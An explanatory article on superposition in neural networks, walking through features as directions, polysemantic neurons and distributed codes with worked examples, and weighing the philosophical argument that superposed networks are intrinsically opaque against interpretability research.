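# Superposition and the Claim That Neural Networks Are Intrinsically Opaque

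## Neurons, activation vectors and features

In research on artificial neural networks, superposition means that part of a network stores more pieces of information than it has separate places for, by letting the pieces overlap. People who build large AI models can inspect every number inside them but still mostly cannot say how the models arrive at their answers. Some go further and argue that networks that store information in superposition will stay opaque to people whatever tools they build. Others reply that existing tools already extract parts that people can read. Both sides use the terms neuron, activation vector, feature and direction, which come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs by studying its insides.

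### What a layer computes

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the output, such as a score for each possible label of a picture or for each word that might come next in a text. The units of the calculation are called neurons, after the nerve cells they loosely resemble. A neuron has one number, a weight, for each entry of the incoming list. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant, and passes the sum through a threshold function. The simplest common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

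Suppose the incoming list is (3, 4) and a neuron has the weights 2 and −1. The sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the ReLU leaves it at 2. With the incoming list (1, 4), the sum would be −2 and the output zero. A second neuron, with weights 0.5 and 1, turns (3, 4) into 5.5. The two neurons form a layer, and its output for the input (3, 4) is the list (2, 5.5). A layer's output for a particular input is its activation vector, and the number of entries in that vector is the layer's dimension, m, which is 2 here. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activation vector depends on the input. Without the threshold function, two layers in a row would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so depth would add nothing.

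The language models behind chatbots arrange such layers in a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers. Each later layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information from one token's stream to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. MLP layers contain neurons of the kind just described, and a further set of weights carries the neurons' outputs back to the stream.

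The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. So at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and all of them have to pass their results through it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream's capacity must be in very high demand, which is one reason to suspect that it carries more separate things than it has entries.

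### Features as directions

Because an activation vector with two entries is a point on a plane, one can draw it as an arrow from the origin. Imagine a layer with m = 2 in a language model, and two properties of a text that it represents: that the text is in French, and that it mentions a dog. Say that the layer stores the first along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6), both arrows of length one. For a text that is strongly French (strength 5) and mentions a dog in passing (strength 2), the activation vector is

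5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (3, 4) + (−1.6, 1.2) = (1.4, 5.2).

Each entry mixes the two properties, so neither 1.4 nor 5.2 is the strength of either property. The first neuron's value, for example, goes up with French and down with dogs. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, recovers both strengths exactly. The dot product of the activation vector with the French direction is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 0.84 + 4.16 = 5, and with the dog direction it is −0.8 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 5.2 = −1.12 + 3.12 = 2.

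This readout is the same weighted sum that a neuron computes. A neuron in the next layer with weights 0.6 and 0.8 would receive the French strength directly, without a separate decoding step.

The recovery was exact because the two directions are orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles and their dot product is zero (0.6 × −0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0). Directions whose dot product is not zero overlap. A plane has room for only two mutually orthogonal directions, and a layer of dimension m has room for m. If we add a third feature to the example, for text about cooking, its direction must overlap with at least one of the others. If that direction is (1, 0), its dot product with the activation vector above gives cooking a strength of 1.4, although the text has nothing to do with cooking. The 1.4 comes entirely from the other two features (5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8). This error is called interference,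 and the arguments for and against readable networks depend a good deal on how large it gets and what can remove it.

The claim that trained networks in general work like this example is the linear representation hypothesis. In words, a layer represents properties of the input as directions, and its activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. As a formula, in the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the research on the subject,

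h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ,

where h is the activation vector, fᵢ the value of feature i, wᵢ its direction, and the sum runs over all d features. If d is larger than m, some of the directions must overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that a representation can be broken down into features that a person can understand independently of one another. The second is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Only the step from feature values to the activation vector needs to be linear. The features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, since a weighted sum of letters can't determine whether a text is about cooking.

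Their reasons for believing it are partly empirical. In word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models and their simpler predecessors, the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. They cite this result with a caution. They also argue that linear features are easier for networks to use. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, whereas a feature stored in another format would take several layers to unpack. This makes linear storage a likely outcome of training, but not the only possible one. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reports exceptions such as days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles.

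Finding a candidate direction for a property is not hard if one can name the property in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates this with a model of three neurons. A researcher feeds the model many texts about cats and averages the activation vectors. If the average is something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from the origin to that point is the candidate direction for "cat". Finding the directions of features that nobody has thought to name is harder.

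### What counts as a feature

The formula does not specify what the fᵢ are values of, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. The broadest definition counts any scalar function of the input as a feature, meaning anything that assigns a single number to each input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, uses this definition in its glossary. The problem, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is that "cat plus car" then qualifies as a feature just as much as "cat" or "car" does, although it looks like a mixture of the two.

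A narrower definition requires a feature to be a property that humans understand. It fits the examples that first got people interested, but it excludes too much. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, detected a chemical regularity that no chemist had noticed, we would still want to call that a feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also makes the features of one model depend on the behaviour of a larger model that may not exist.

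The choice of definition matters for the dispute about opacity. When Shi and colleagues connect their formula to real data, they take features to be interpretable properties of the input. No feature could then be beyond human understanding, and the only open question would be how much of the network's behaviour the features account for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another recent survey, uses the concept as its basic unit, meaning a distinct and reusable piece of information, and allows for concepts that humans lack the vocabulary to describe. A researcher could then have a complete list of a network's features and still be unable to understand some of them. A feature can instead be defined as a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. This definition leaves open both whether humans can understand every feature and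 how much of the network's behaviour the features account for.

The same choice affects the linear representation hypothesis. Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features one assumes, so any test of the hypothesis also tests some list of features.

### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone who has a model's weights can reproduce its behaviour exactly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* states that the company understands the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but does not understand why those operations result in the behaviour that people see. No one designs the weights individually. Training adjusts millions or billions of them at each step to improve performance, and leaves no record of what any of them is for.

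The neuron with the weights 2 and −1 shows the gap on a small scale. It is active exactly when the first incoming number is more than half the second, but this rule can't be interpreted without knowing what the two numbers represent. In a real network, they are usually the outputs of earlier neurons that present the same problem. One could trace the chain back to the input, but in a model with trillions of weights the resulting expression would be too large for anyone to understand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare the task to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. They also observe that developers and users routinely discover abilities in a large model years after its training, including harmful ones, even though the developers had the weights all along.

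Another obstacle, besides size, is that the individual entries in the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the French-and-dog example, a suitable rotation turns the activation vector (1.4, 5.2) into (5, 2), with French on the first axis and dogs on the second. A complete printout of either version's weights is equally correct, but only the rotated one is easy to read. A reader who has the weights therefore still does not know which directions to look along.

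MLP layers are different because the threshold function acts on each entry separately, so rotating the activation vector would change the result. Elhage, Hume and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for entries that the architecture singles out in this way. These seemed the parts of a network most likely to line up with single features without help.

### One neuron, one meaning?

That was the hope of Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, who spent thousands of hours studying neurons in image networks, above all InceptionV1, a network from 2014. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network and that people can rigorously study and understand them. They found that a feature was often simply a neuron. Their best example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles. Photographs that strongly activated one of these neurons contained curves at the right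 angle, and so did images the researchers generated to activate it. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started. They could work out how the network detected curves from the weights feeding these neurons, and when they set weights by hand to use the same method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. So in favourable cases, people can understand the weights once they know what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to.

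Many neurons responded to several unrelated things. One of them, labelled 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues concluded that these had no common element. They called such neurons polysemantic and explained that they make it hard to interpret a network from its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that cannot be considered separately. In one layer, they found a neuron that responded cleanly to cars, with wheels below and windows above, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They named this superposition and supposed that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same spot.

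Language models looked harder to interpret. By 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues had reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be rare in them. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, tried in 2023 to interpret the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, and succeeded with 1.7% of them.

Cammarata has since changed his mind. In an October 2026 essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argues that 4e:55 responds to V shapes and was never a cat-and-car neuron. It also fires for flames and fox faces, while round shapes lower its activation, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* recounts. Using newer tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, his preliminary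 estimate is about 90% of the units he audited. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as those extracted by sparse autoencoders, which were built to replace neurons as the units of analysis.

Commentators dispute how far this overturns the 2020 finding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything*, his long review of the essay, that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Even if the percentages held up, Nanda would still worry that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

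## The argument that superposition makes networks intrinsically opaque

Reading a network one neuron at a time fails when its neurons respond to several unrelated things. People who call networks intrinsically opaque make the much stronger claim that no way of reading them will ever work for humans. Writers on the subject often conflate the two claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

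### Relative and intrinsic opacity

Much of the discussion uses definitions that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He calls it essentially epistemically opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because computers run through too many steps too quickly for any human or group of humans to follow in practice.

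Only the weaker definition mentions a time, so something opaque in that sense can later become understood. Egyptian hieroglyphs were opaque to everyone in 1800, but a few decades later some scholars could read them, even though human nature hadn't changed. Something essentially opaque to humans can't become understood in this way unless human nature changes.

A neural network is relatively opaque if people can't read it with their current methods, knowledge and effort. It is intrinsically opaque if people couldn't read it with any possible tools or effort. Philosophers also call this essential opacity. The failure of every existing tool would establish only relative opacity, because intrinsic opacity is a claim about all possible tools, and a single tool that worked would refute that claim.

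### Impossible for whom, and with what tools?

Humphreys allowed that better tools could remove some of the opacity he described. When the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss suggested that mathematicians might one day introduce new functions that solve a simulation's equations directly, he replied that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, interprets "impossible" in the same practical way for AI. Limited time, money and computing power restrict what a person can know about a system, so techniques that use these more efficiently make it possible to know more. Zednik accepts that some systems may stay opaque even to the most powerful techniques.

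Opacity also depends on the observer. Facchini and Termine point out in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that researchers who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built like a brain could carry out high-level vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease will find a deep network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals the biological mechanism. If opacity always depends on the observer, "intrinsically opaque" has to mean opaque to every human observer, however well equipped.

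It is less obvious what equipment should count. If a second neural network explains the first in fluent English but nobody can check the explanations, its users have only swapped one opaque system for another. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses a comparable case in mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Colour Theorem by having a computer check 1,834 cases, which took over a month. No one can check the whole proof by hand, but Duede and Davey still count the result as mathematical knowledge, because the program did what a mathematician would have done and its programmers understood how. The output of a neural network trained to recognise colourable maps would not qualify. However, if a network writes out a proof and a transparent proof-checker confirms it, people gain knowledge even though the network stays opaque.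 By the same standard, an opaque system could suggest what a feature means, provided that people understand the test used to check the suggestion.

The requirement to know all the relevant elements is very demanding. No single person knows every line of a large operating system, so by this standard operating systems may be essentially opaque to each of us, and few people find that alarming. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This seems a better way to think about networks, since researchers might come to understand most of what matters in a model but never all of it.

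Humphreys's definition of opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls a trained network fully transparent as mathematics and yet largely unintelligible. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers the definition too narrow, and it does seem to fit poorly when people know every number in a network and still don't understand it. But one can keep the definition by choosing the right elements. Zednik argues that the representations a network has learned are often far more relevant for explaining its behaviour than the individual connection weights. On that view, the elements that matter for superposition are the features and what the network does with them.

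### Who makes the claim

Some writers on deep learning claim essential opacity but call it epistemic opacity, which is the name of the weaker claim. Duede, citing Humphreys, calls a process epistemically opaque when it is impossible for a scientist to know all the relevant factors, and applies the term to deep networks. But that is the definition of essential opacity, and ordinary opacity requires only that the scientist does not know all the factors. Duede and Davey call the relevant factors in a trained network "fundamentally unsurveyable", and attribute this mainly to high dimensionality, nonlinearity and the partly random way in which training sets the weights. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't rule out that someone will find a method for surveying the factors.

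According to Facchini and Termine, most technical researchers on explainable AI tacitly adopt a "received view" that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, resulting from their complexity and from the fact that they do not compute with symbols. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) reports the philosopher Daniel Kostić's related claim that the complexity of these networks makes complete knowledge of their components, activities and organisation practically unattainable from the outset. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) concerns the training process, which stays opaque even to people with full access to it, perhaps because of more intrinsic properties of the training method. A person could accept this and still hope to understand the finished network, just as one can read a text without knowing how it was written.

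The philosophical argument closest to the argument from superposition is in Humphreys's later work, which Ratti (2026) describes and criticises in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Humphreys calls deep networks representationally opaque, partly because their representations are distributed and implicit. A representation is implicit if people need an inference or a transformation to find out what it refers to. Taken literally, this definition supports only relative opacity, because the representation becomes readable once someone finds the transformation.

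No single work seems to state the argument from superposition in full. The version below is a reconstruction that combines the claim from philosophy that deep networks are essentially opaque with the idea of superposition from interpretability research.

### The argument in six steps

1. Networks need more features than they have dimensions. This is an empirical claim about the tasks people train networks on, although the count depends on the definition of a feature.
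2. Training therefore packs the features into overlapping directions. The overlap follows mathematically once a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Whether training stores the extra features at all, when it could drop them, is an empirical question.
3. Nobody can read such a code neuron by neuron. This is partly mathematical. Every feature's direction has at least one non-zero entry, so if there are more features than neurons, at least two features must share a neuron. How many neurons are mixed, and how badly, is empirical, and the dispute over Cammarata's percentages is about exactly that.
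4. No other method recovers features that people can read. Mathematics can establish when the features are recoverable in principle, and experiments can establish whether real networks meet the conditions. What counts as readable is a conceptual question.
5. Even if people recovered the features, they could not read the computation that the network performs on them. This is an empirical claim, which also depends on a conceptual decision about what it takes to have read a computation.
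6. Nobody can remove the packing without losing capability. This is empirical.

The conclusion is that capable networks are intrinsically opaque. This last step is conceptual, because it goes from facts about networks to a permanent limit on what people can understand.

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true of a network that is easy to read. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The layer has more features than dimensions, the directions overlap, and each neuron takes part in at least two features. If only the second feature is active, with strength 4, the activation vector is (−2, 3.46), and neither number is the strength of a feature. The vector's dot products with the three directions are −2, 4 and −2, up to rounding. Setting the negative values to zero, as a ReLU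 does, gives 0, 4 and 0, the correct strengths of the three features.

The method depends on sparsity. If the first and second features were both active with strength 4, it would give a strength of 2 for each. The example shows that a network can be unreadable neuron by neuron without being unreadable. It does not show that people can read real networks, which have many features active at once and do not come with a list of directions. Without step 4 or step 5, the argument establishes only that people need a better method than inspecting neurons, which is relative opacity.

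It also follows that superposition alone does not make a network opaque. The two-neuron layer has superposition, and a student could work through it in a few minutes. Conversely, a model with billions of neurons, each with one clear meaning, might still be too large for anyone to understand. An argument for intrinsic opacity based on size does not need steps 1 to 4.

### What the later steps would have to show

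Intrinsic opacity would have to hold for every possible tool, so the failure of particular tools can't establish step 4. Lost information can't establish it either, because in a simple layered network, later layers can't use information that is missing from the activation vector. In the two-neuron example, if all three features are active with strength 4, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), just as if none were active. No tool could tell the two cases apart from the vector, but neither could the next layer, which receives only that vector. Any feature that later layers do use must change the activation vector, and people can measure that change.

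The only remaining support for step 4 is human limits. We might recover the features and still not understand them, or there might be too many for us to examine. Superposition alone gives little reason to believe this.

Another possible reason to call networks opaque is that different methods, or different settings of one method, produce different lists of features. Researchers often take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true list, but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there has to be one. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the correct one, and a network might likewise have several decompositions that suit different purposes. If so, differences between lists would not by themselves show that people can't read the network, though it would be harder to say what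 researchers have learned from any one list.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite of steps 4 and 5. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, that is, perform well on unseen inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. There is some reason to expect structure in such networks, because a network that only memorised its training data would fail on new inputs. One that succeeds must have picked up regularities, and anything with regularities can be described more briefly.

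Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a shorter description is not necessarily one that people can follow. A compressed file, for example, is no easier to understand than the original. They also concede that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, just as physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from particle physics. That possibility would support step 5. Neither side has a proof, and the optimists call their principle a conjecture.

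Step 6 plays a different role from steps 4 and 5. If someone learned to train an equally capable network without overlapping features, existing networks would be just as opaque as before, but overlapping features would no longer make opacity unavoidable in capable networks.

### The connectionist version of the dispute

Cognitive scientists and philosophers had a similar debate in the late 1980s about connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that intuitive thinking can generally be described completely, formally and precisely only below the level of concepts, in terms of the activity of many units. In his view, descriptions that use ordinary concepts are approximations, as Newton's mechanics is an approximation to modern physics.

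In another essay of that period, Smolensky used the example of coffee. Subtracting the activity pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it appears in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves a different one, so the network has no single pattern for coffee across all contexts. In present terms, this amounts to doubting that a concept has one fixed direction.

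The thesis is weaker than the claim that networks are intrinsically opaque. Even if it is true, people may still be able to write down the lower-level description exactly, and concept-level descriptions may still be good enough for many purposes, as Newton's mechanics is for designing bridges.

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a harsher conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate items. Someone may have two beliefs that would each be a reason to go to the office, but go because of only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements, such as that dogs have fur. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more. The weights differed throughout, and the researchers could find no part of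 either network that stood for a particular statement. Every weight contributed to every answer, so they thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused an answer. They concluded that if human minds work like this, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

The network had only about 70 connections, so neither its size nor limited human effort can explain the result. The claim was that there was nothing separate to find, which would make step 4 true in the most radical way.

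They anticipated the reply that beliefs are patterns of activity in the hidden units, and answered that such patterns come and go from moment to moment, whereas a person's beliefs persist. The philosopher Andy Clark objected that they had looked at the wrong level of description. He pointed to NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text. Its units showed no clear pattern individually, but when researchers grouped its hidden-layer patterns by similarity, vowels separated from consonants. Smolensky also argued, in 1995, that even their own small network has belief-like states with distinct causal roles, if one describes its weights as a whole instead of looking for a separate part for each statement. Stich was not persuaded by these objections and wrote a reply with Ted Warfield.

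Clark's objection shows why searching through individual units and weights can't settle whether a network stores beliefs. The researchers who analysed NETtalk found its grouping into vowels and consonants only by comparing patterns across the whole hidden layer. The objection doesn't show that a network stores beliefs in the everyday sense, since such a grouping is very different from a belief that dogs have fur.

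## Distributed, polysemantic and superposed codes

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody can read a superposed code neuron by neuron. Writers often use "distributed", "polysemantic" and "superposed" interchangeably for such codes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes superposition as a feature spreading over several neurons while each neuron mixes several features. Some codes that fit this description are easy to read, and some have no overlapping directions.

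### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions. A local representation has a separate unit for each item, whereas a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each item, and each unit takes part in representing many items.

Binary numbers are a distributed code. Four neurons that are each on or off can represent the 16 numbers from 0 to 15 if they stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1. Eleven is 8 + 2 + 1, so the first, third and fourth neurons are on. No neuron stands for eleven, and the third neuron is on for eight numbers (2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15). That list looks odd to someone who sees only the third neuron, but anyone who knows the place values can read every pattern. Screens represent colours in a similar way. They have no yellow channel, so they show yellow as full red and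 full green with no blue.

Hinton and colleagues showed that a distributed code can work even when the items have little in common. They considered a network that maps written words to meanings, where a meaning is a set of elements and each word has only some of them. Each unit in the middle layer responds to a whole set of words, for instance all those with a certain beginning, and supports every element of meaning that any of its words has. The network accepts an element only if all the active units support it. The elements of the correct word always pass. A wrong element passes only by coincidence, and the probability of that is

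(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u,

where p is the share of words that have the element, w the number of words each unit responds to, and u the number of active units. Suppose that each unit responds to 40 words and that ten units are active. If 1% of words have the element, a single unit has a 32% chance of wrongly supporting it, but all ten do so only about 13 times in a million. If 10% of words have it, the error rate rises to about 85%. The units can therefore be very unspecific, as long as the elements of meaning are sparse.

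Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on 20 words, with 20 units in the middle layer, and it learned to give the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable and did not wipe out any single word. A researcher who removed the units one by one would therefore have found no unit dedicated to a particular word, even though the intact network decoded the words almost perfectly.

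Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that "distributed" covers more than one strategy. Suppose a layer must represent four colours in combination with four shapes, which makes 16 coloured shapes. A local code needs 16 neurons. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. It spreads a red circle over two neurons, but each neuron has one clear meaning. A dense code gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own arbitrary pattern over four neurons, so each neuron is on for eight coloured shapes that need not have anything in common.

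People can still read the dense code with a key of 16 lines, but the key doubles in length with every added neuron and would have about 10³⁰ lines for 100 neurons. Some distributed codes would therefore be unreadable in practice, because their keys have no structure that would let anyone shorten them, whereas the key to binary numbers is just the place values and fits on one line however many digits there are. Dense codes also have drawbacks for the network itself. Olah points out that a later neuron generally can't pick out all the red shapes from a dense code with one weighted sum, and a layer that uses such a code can't represent two objects at the same time.

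### When a neuron counts as polysemantic

To call a neuron polysemantic, a researcher has to decide that the properties it responds to are unrelated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a clear case, in which the input features vary independently and do not interact in the process that produced the data. A neuron that combines such features is certainly polysemantic. Researchers can set up these conditions in a toy model, but in a language model they have to judge whether the properties are related.

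The judgement can change the result a great deal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, the sets of neurons for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But both classes are film reviews, so a neuron that responds to film vocabulary would count as polysemantic by this test.

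A neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may seem polysemantic but be detecting a single property, the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with activations for pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing the word made the activations more alike than sharing the meaning did. When they adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for such word detectors in GPT-2, about 10% of the neurons it had flagged were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound, but in their results most of the flagged neurons stayed flagged.

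### Rotating a clean code by 45 degrees

Even clearly polysemantic neurons do not prove that feature directions overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), so each neuron's activation is the strength of one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). These are still perpendicular, but each neuron now responds to both features. For features with strengths 5 and 2, the activation vector changes from (5, 2) to about (2.12, 4.95).

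Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and the vector's dot products with them are still 5 and 2. Rotating the vector back by 45 degrees recovers the clean code exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why they define superposition in terms of directions and not neurons. A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the dot products between directions.

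Explanations of polysemantic neurons often miss that they can occur without superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on deep learning, attributes them to superposition on the grounds that neurons need not line up with the feature directions. The same is true of the rotated code, which has no superposition.

Whether rotation can explain polysemantic neurons depends on the type of layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if a feature can be active on its own with positive strength, its direction in the layer's output has no negative entries. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, so the directions can be orthogonal only if no neuron responds to both features. A neuron directly after a ReLU that responds to two linearly stored features is therefore evidence that their directions overlap. Rotation is a better fit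 for the residual stream, where entries can be negative. Many language models use smoother or gated threshold functions that let some negative values through, so the ReLU argument applies less strictly to their neurons.

### The definition of superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition that separates these cases. In their setting, the layer has fewer dimensions than there are features. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

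1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a function that takes the activation vector and returns an estimate of each feature's value, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε.

They measure recovery for feature i by

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ],

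where f̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate, E the average over inputs and Var the variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value. Recoverability requires a score of at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

The rotated code fails the first condition, and a layer fails the second if it packs in so many features that no decoder can recover them. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a decoder that only computes weighted sums (plus constants) is good enough, and non-linear otherwise. When there are more features than dimensions and the tolerance is small, linear superposition requires features that vary together, as mentions of December and Christmas do.

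Shi and colleagues illustrate the non-linear kind with a single neuron that stores two features. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first adds 1 to the neuron and the second subtracts 1. The decoder reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. It is wrong only when both are on, because they cancel to zero and it reports neither. Each feature's score is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 if p is 1% but only 0.57 if p is 30%. No linear decoder can score above 0.5, however rare the features are. With a tolerance of 5%, the two features are in superposition only if each is on less than about 4.8% of the time. The same directions can therefore count as superposition on one dataset but not on another.

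The second condition allows any decoder, including ones that nobody has tried yet. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, with directions pointing to the corners of a triangle, a ReLU readout went wrong when two features were active together. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same triangle to store red, green and blue, and point out that the activation vector determines the colour uniquely as long as no more than two of the three are present. So the vector still contained the information when two features were active, but the ReLU readout was too simple to recover it. A colour with all three present can share its vector with another colour. For example, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the vector (1/3, 0).

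The definition of superposition requires that features be recoverable, so the claim that no decoder could read features in superposition contradicts it. That again leaves only human limits to support step 4.

### Polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare

The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is capacity pressure, the incentive to represent more useful features than the layer has dimensions. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that such neurons can also arise by accident, which they called incidental polysemanticity. They trained a small network to reconstruct features passed through a hidden layer that had at least as many neurons as features, with a penalty that favours using few neurons at a time. Under this penalty, each feature tends to settle on one neuron, usually the one that the random starting weights connected to it most strongly.

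Two features can start out closest to the same neuron. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 4,096 chance of this, so we should expect about eight such pairs. In about half of them, one feature raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it. The output ReLUs can then distinguish the two features, so training does not separate them. This leaves about four polysemantic neurons in a layer where more than 3,800 neurons are unused. Experiments with 256 features and different numbers of neurons came close to this estimate.

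Only one feature was active at a time in this setup, so sharing a neuron never hurt performance. If the two features had often appeared together, they would have cancelled each other, creating pressure during training to move one of them. The result is therefore most relevant to features that rarely occur together. It also does not separate polysemanticity from overlap, since the two features lie in exactly opposite directions and a decoder can still recover both. They meet the conditions of interference and recoverability even though the layer had ample room to represent them separately. Having more features than dimensions guarantees overlap, but overlap can also occur without it.

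Training noise is another suspected cause of polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes neurons polysemantic by leading networks to store features redundantly across several neurons.

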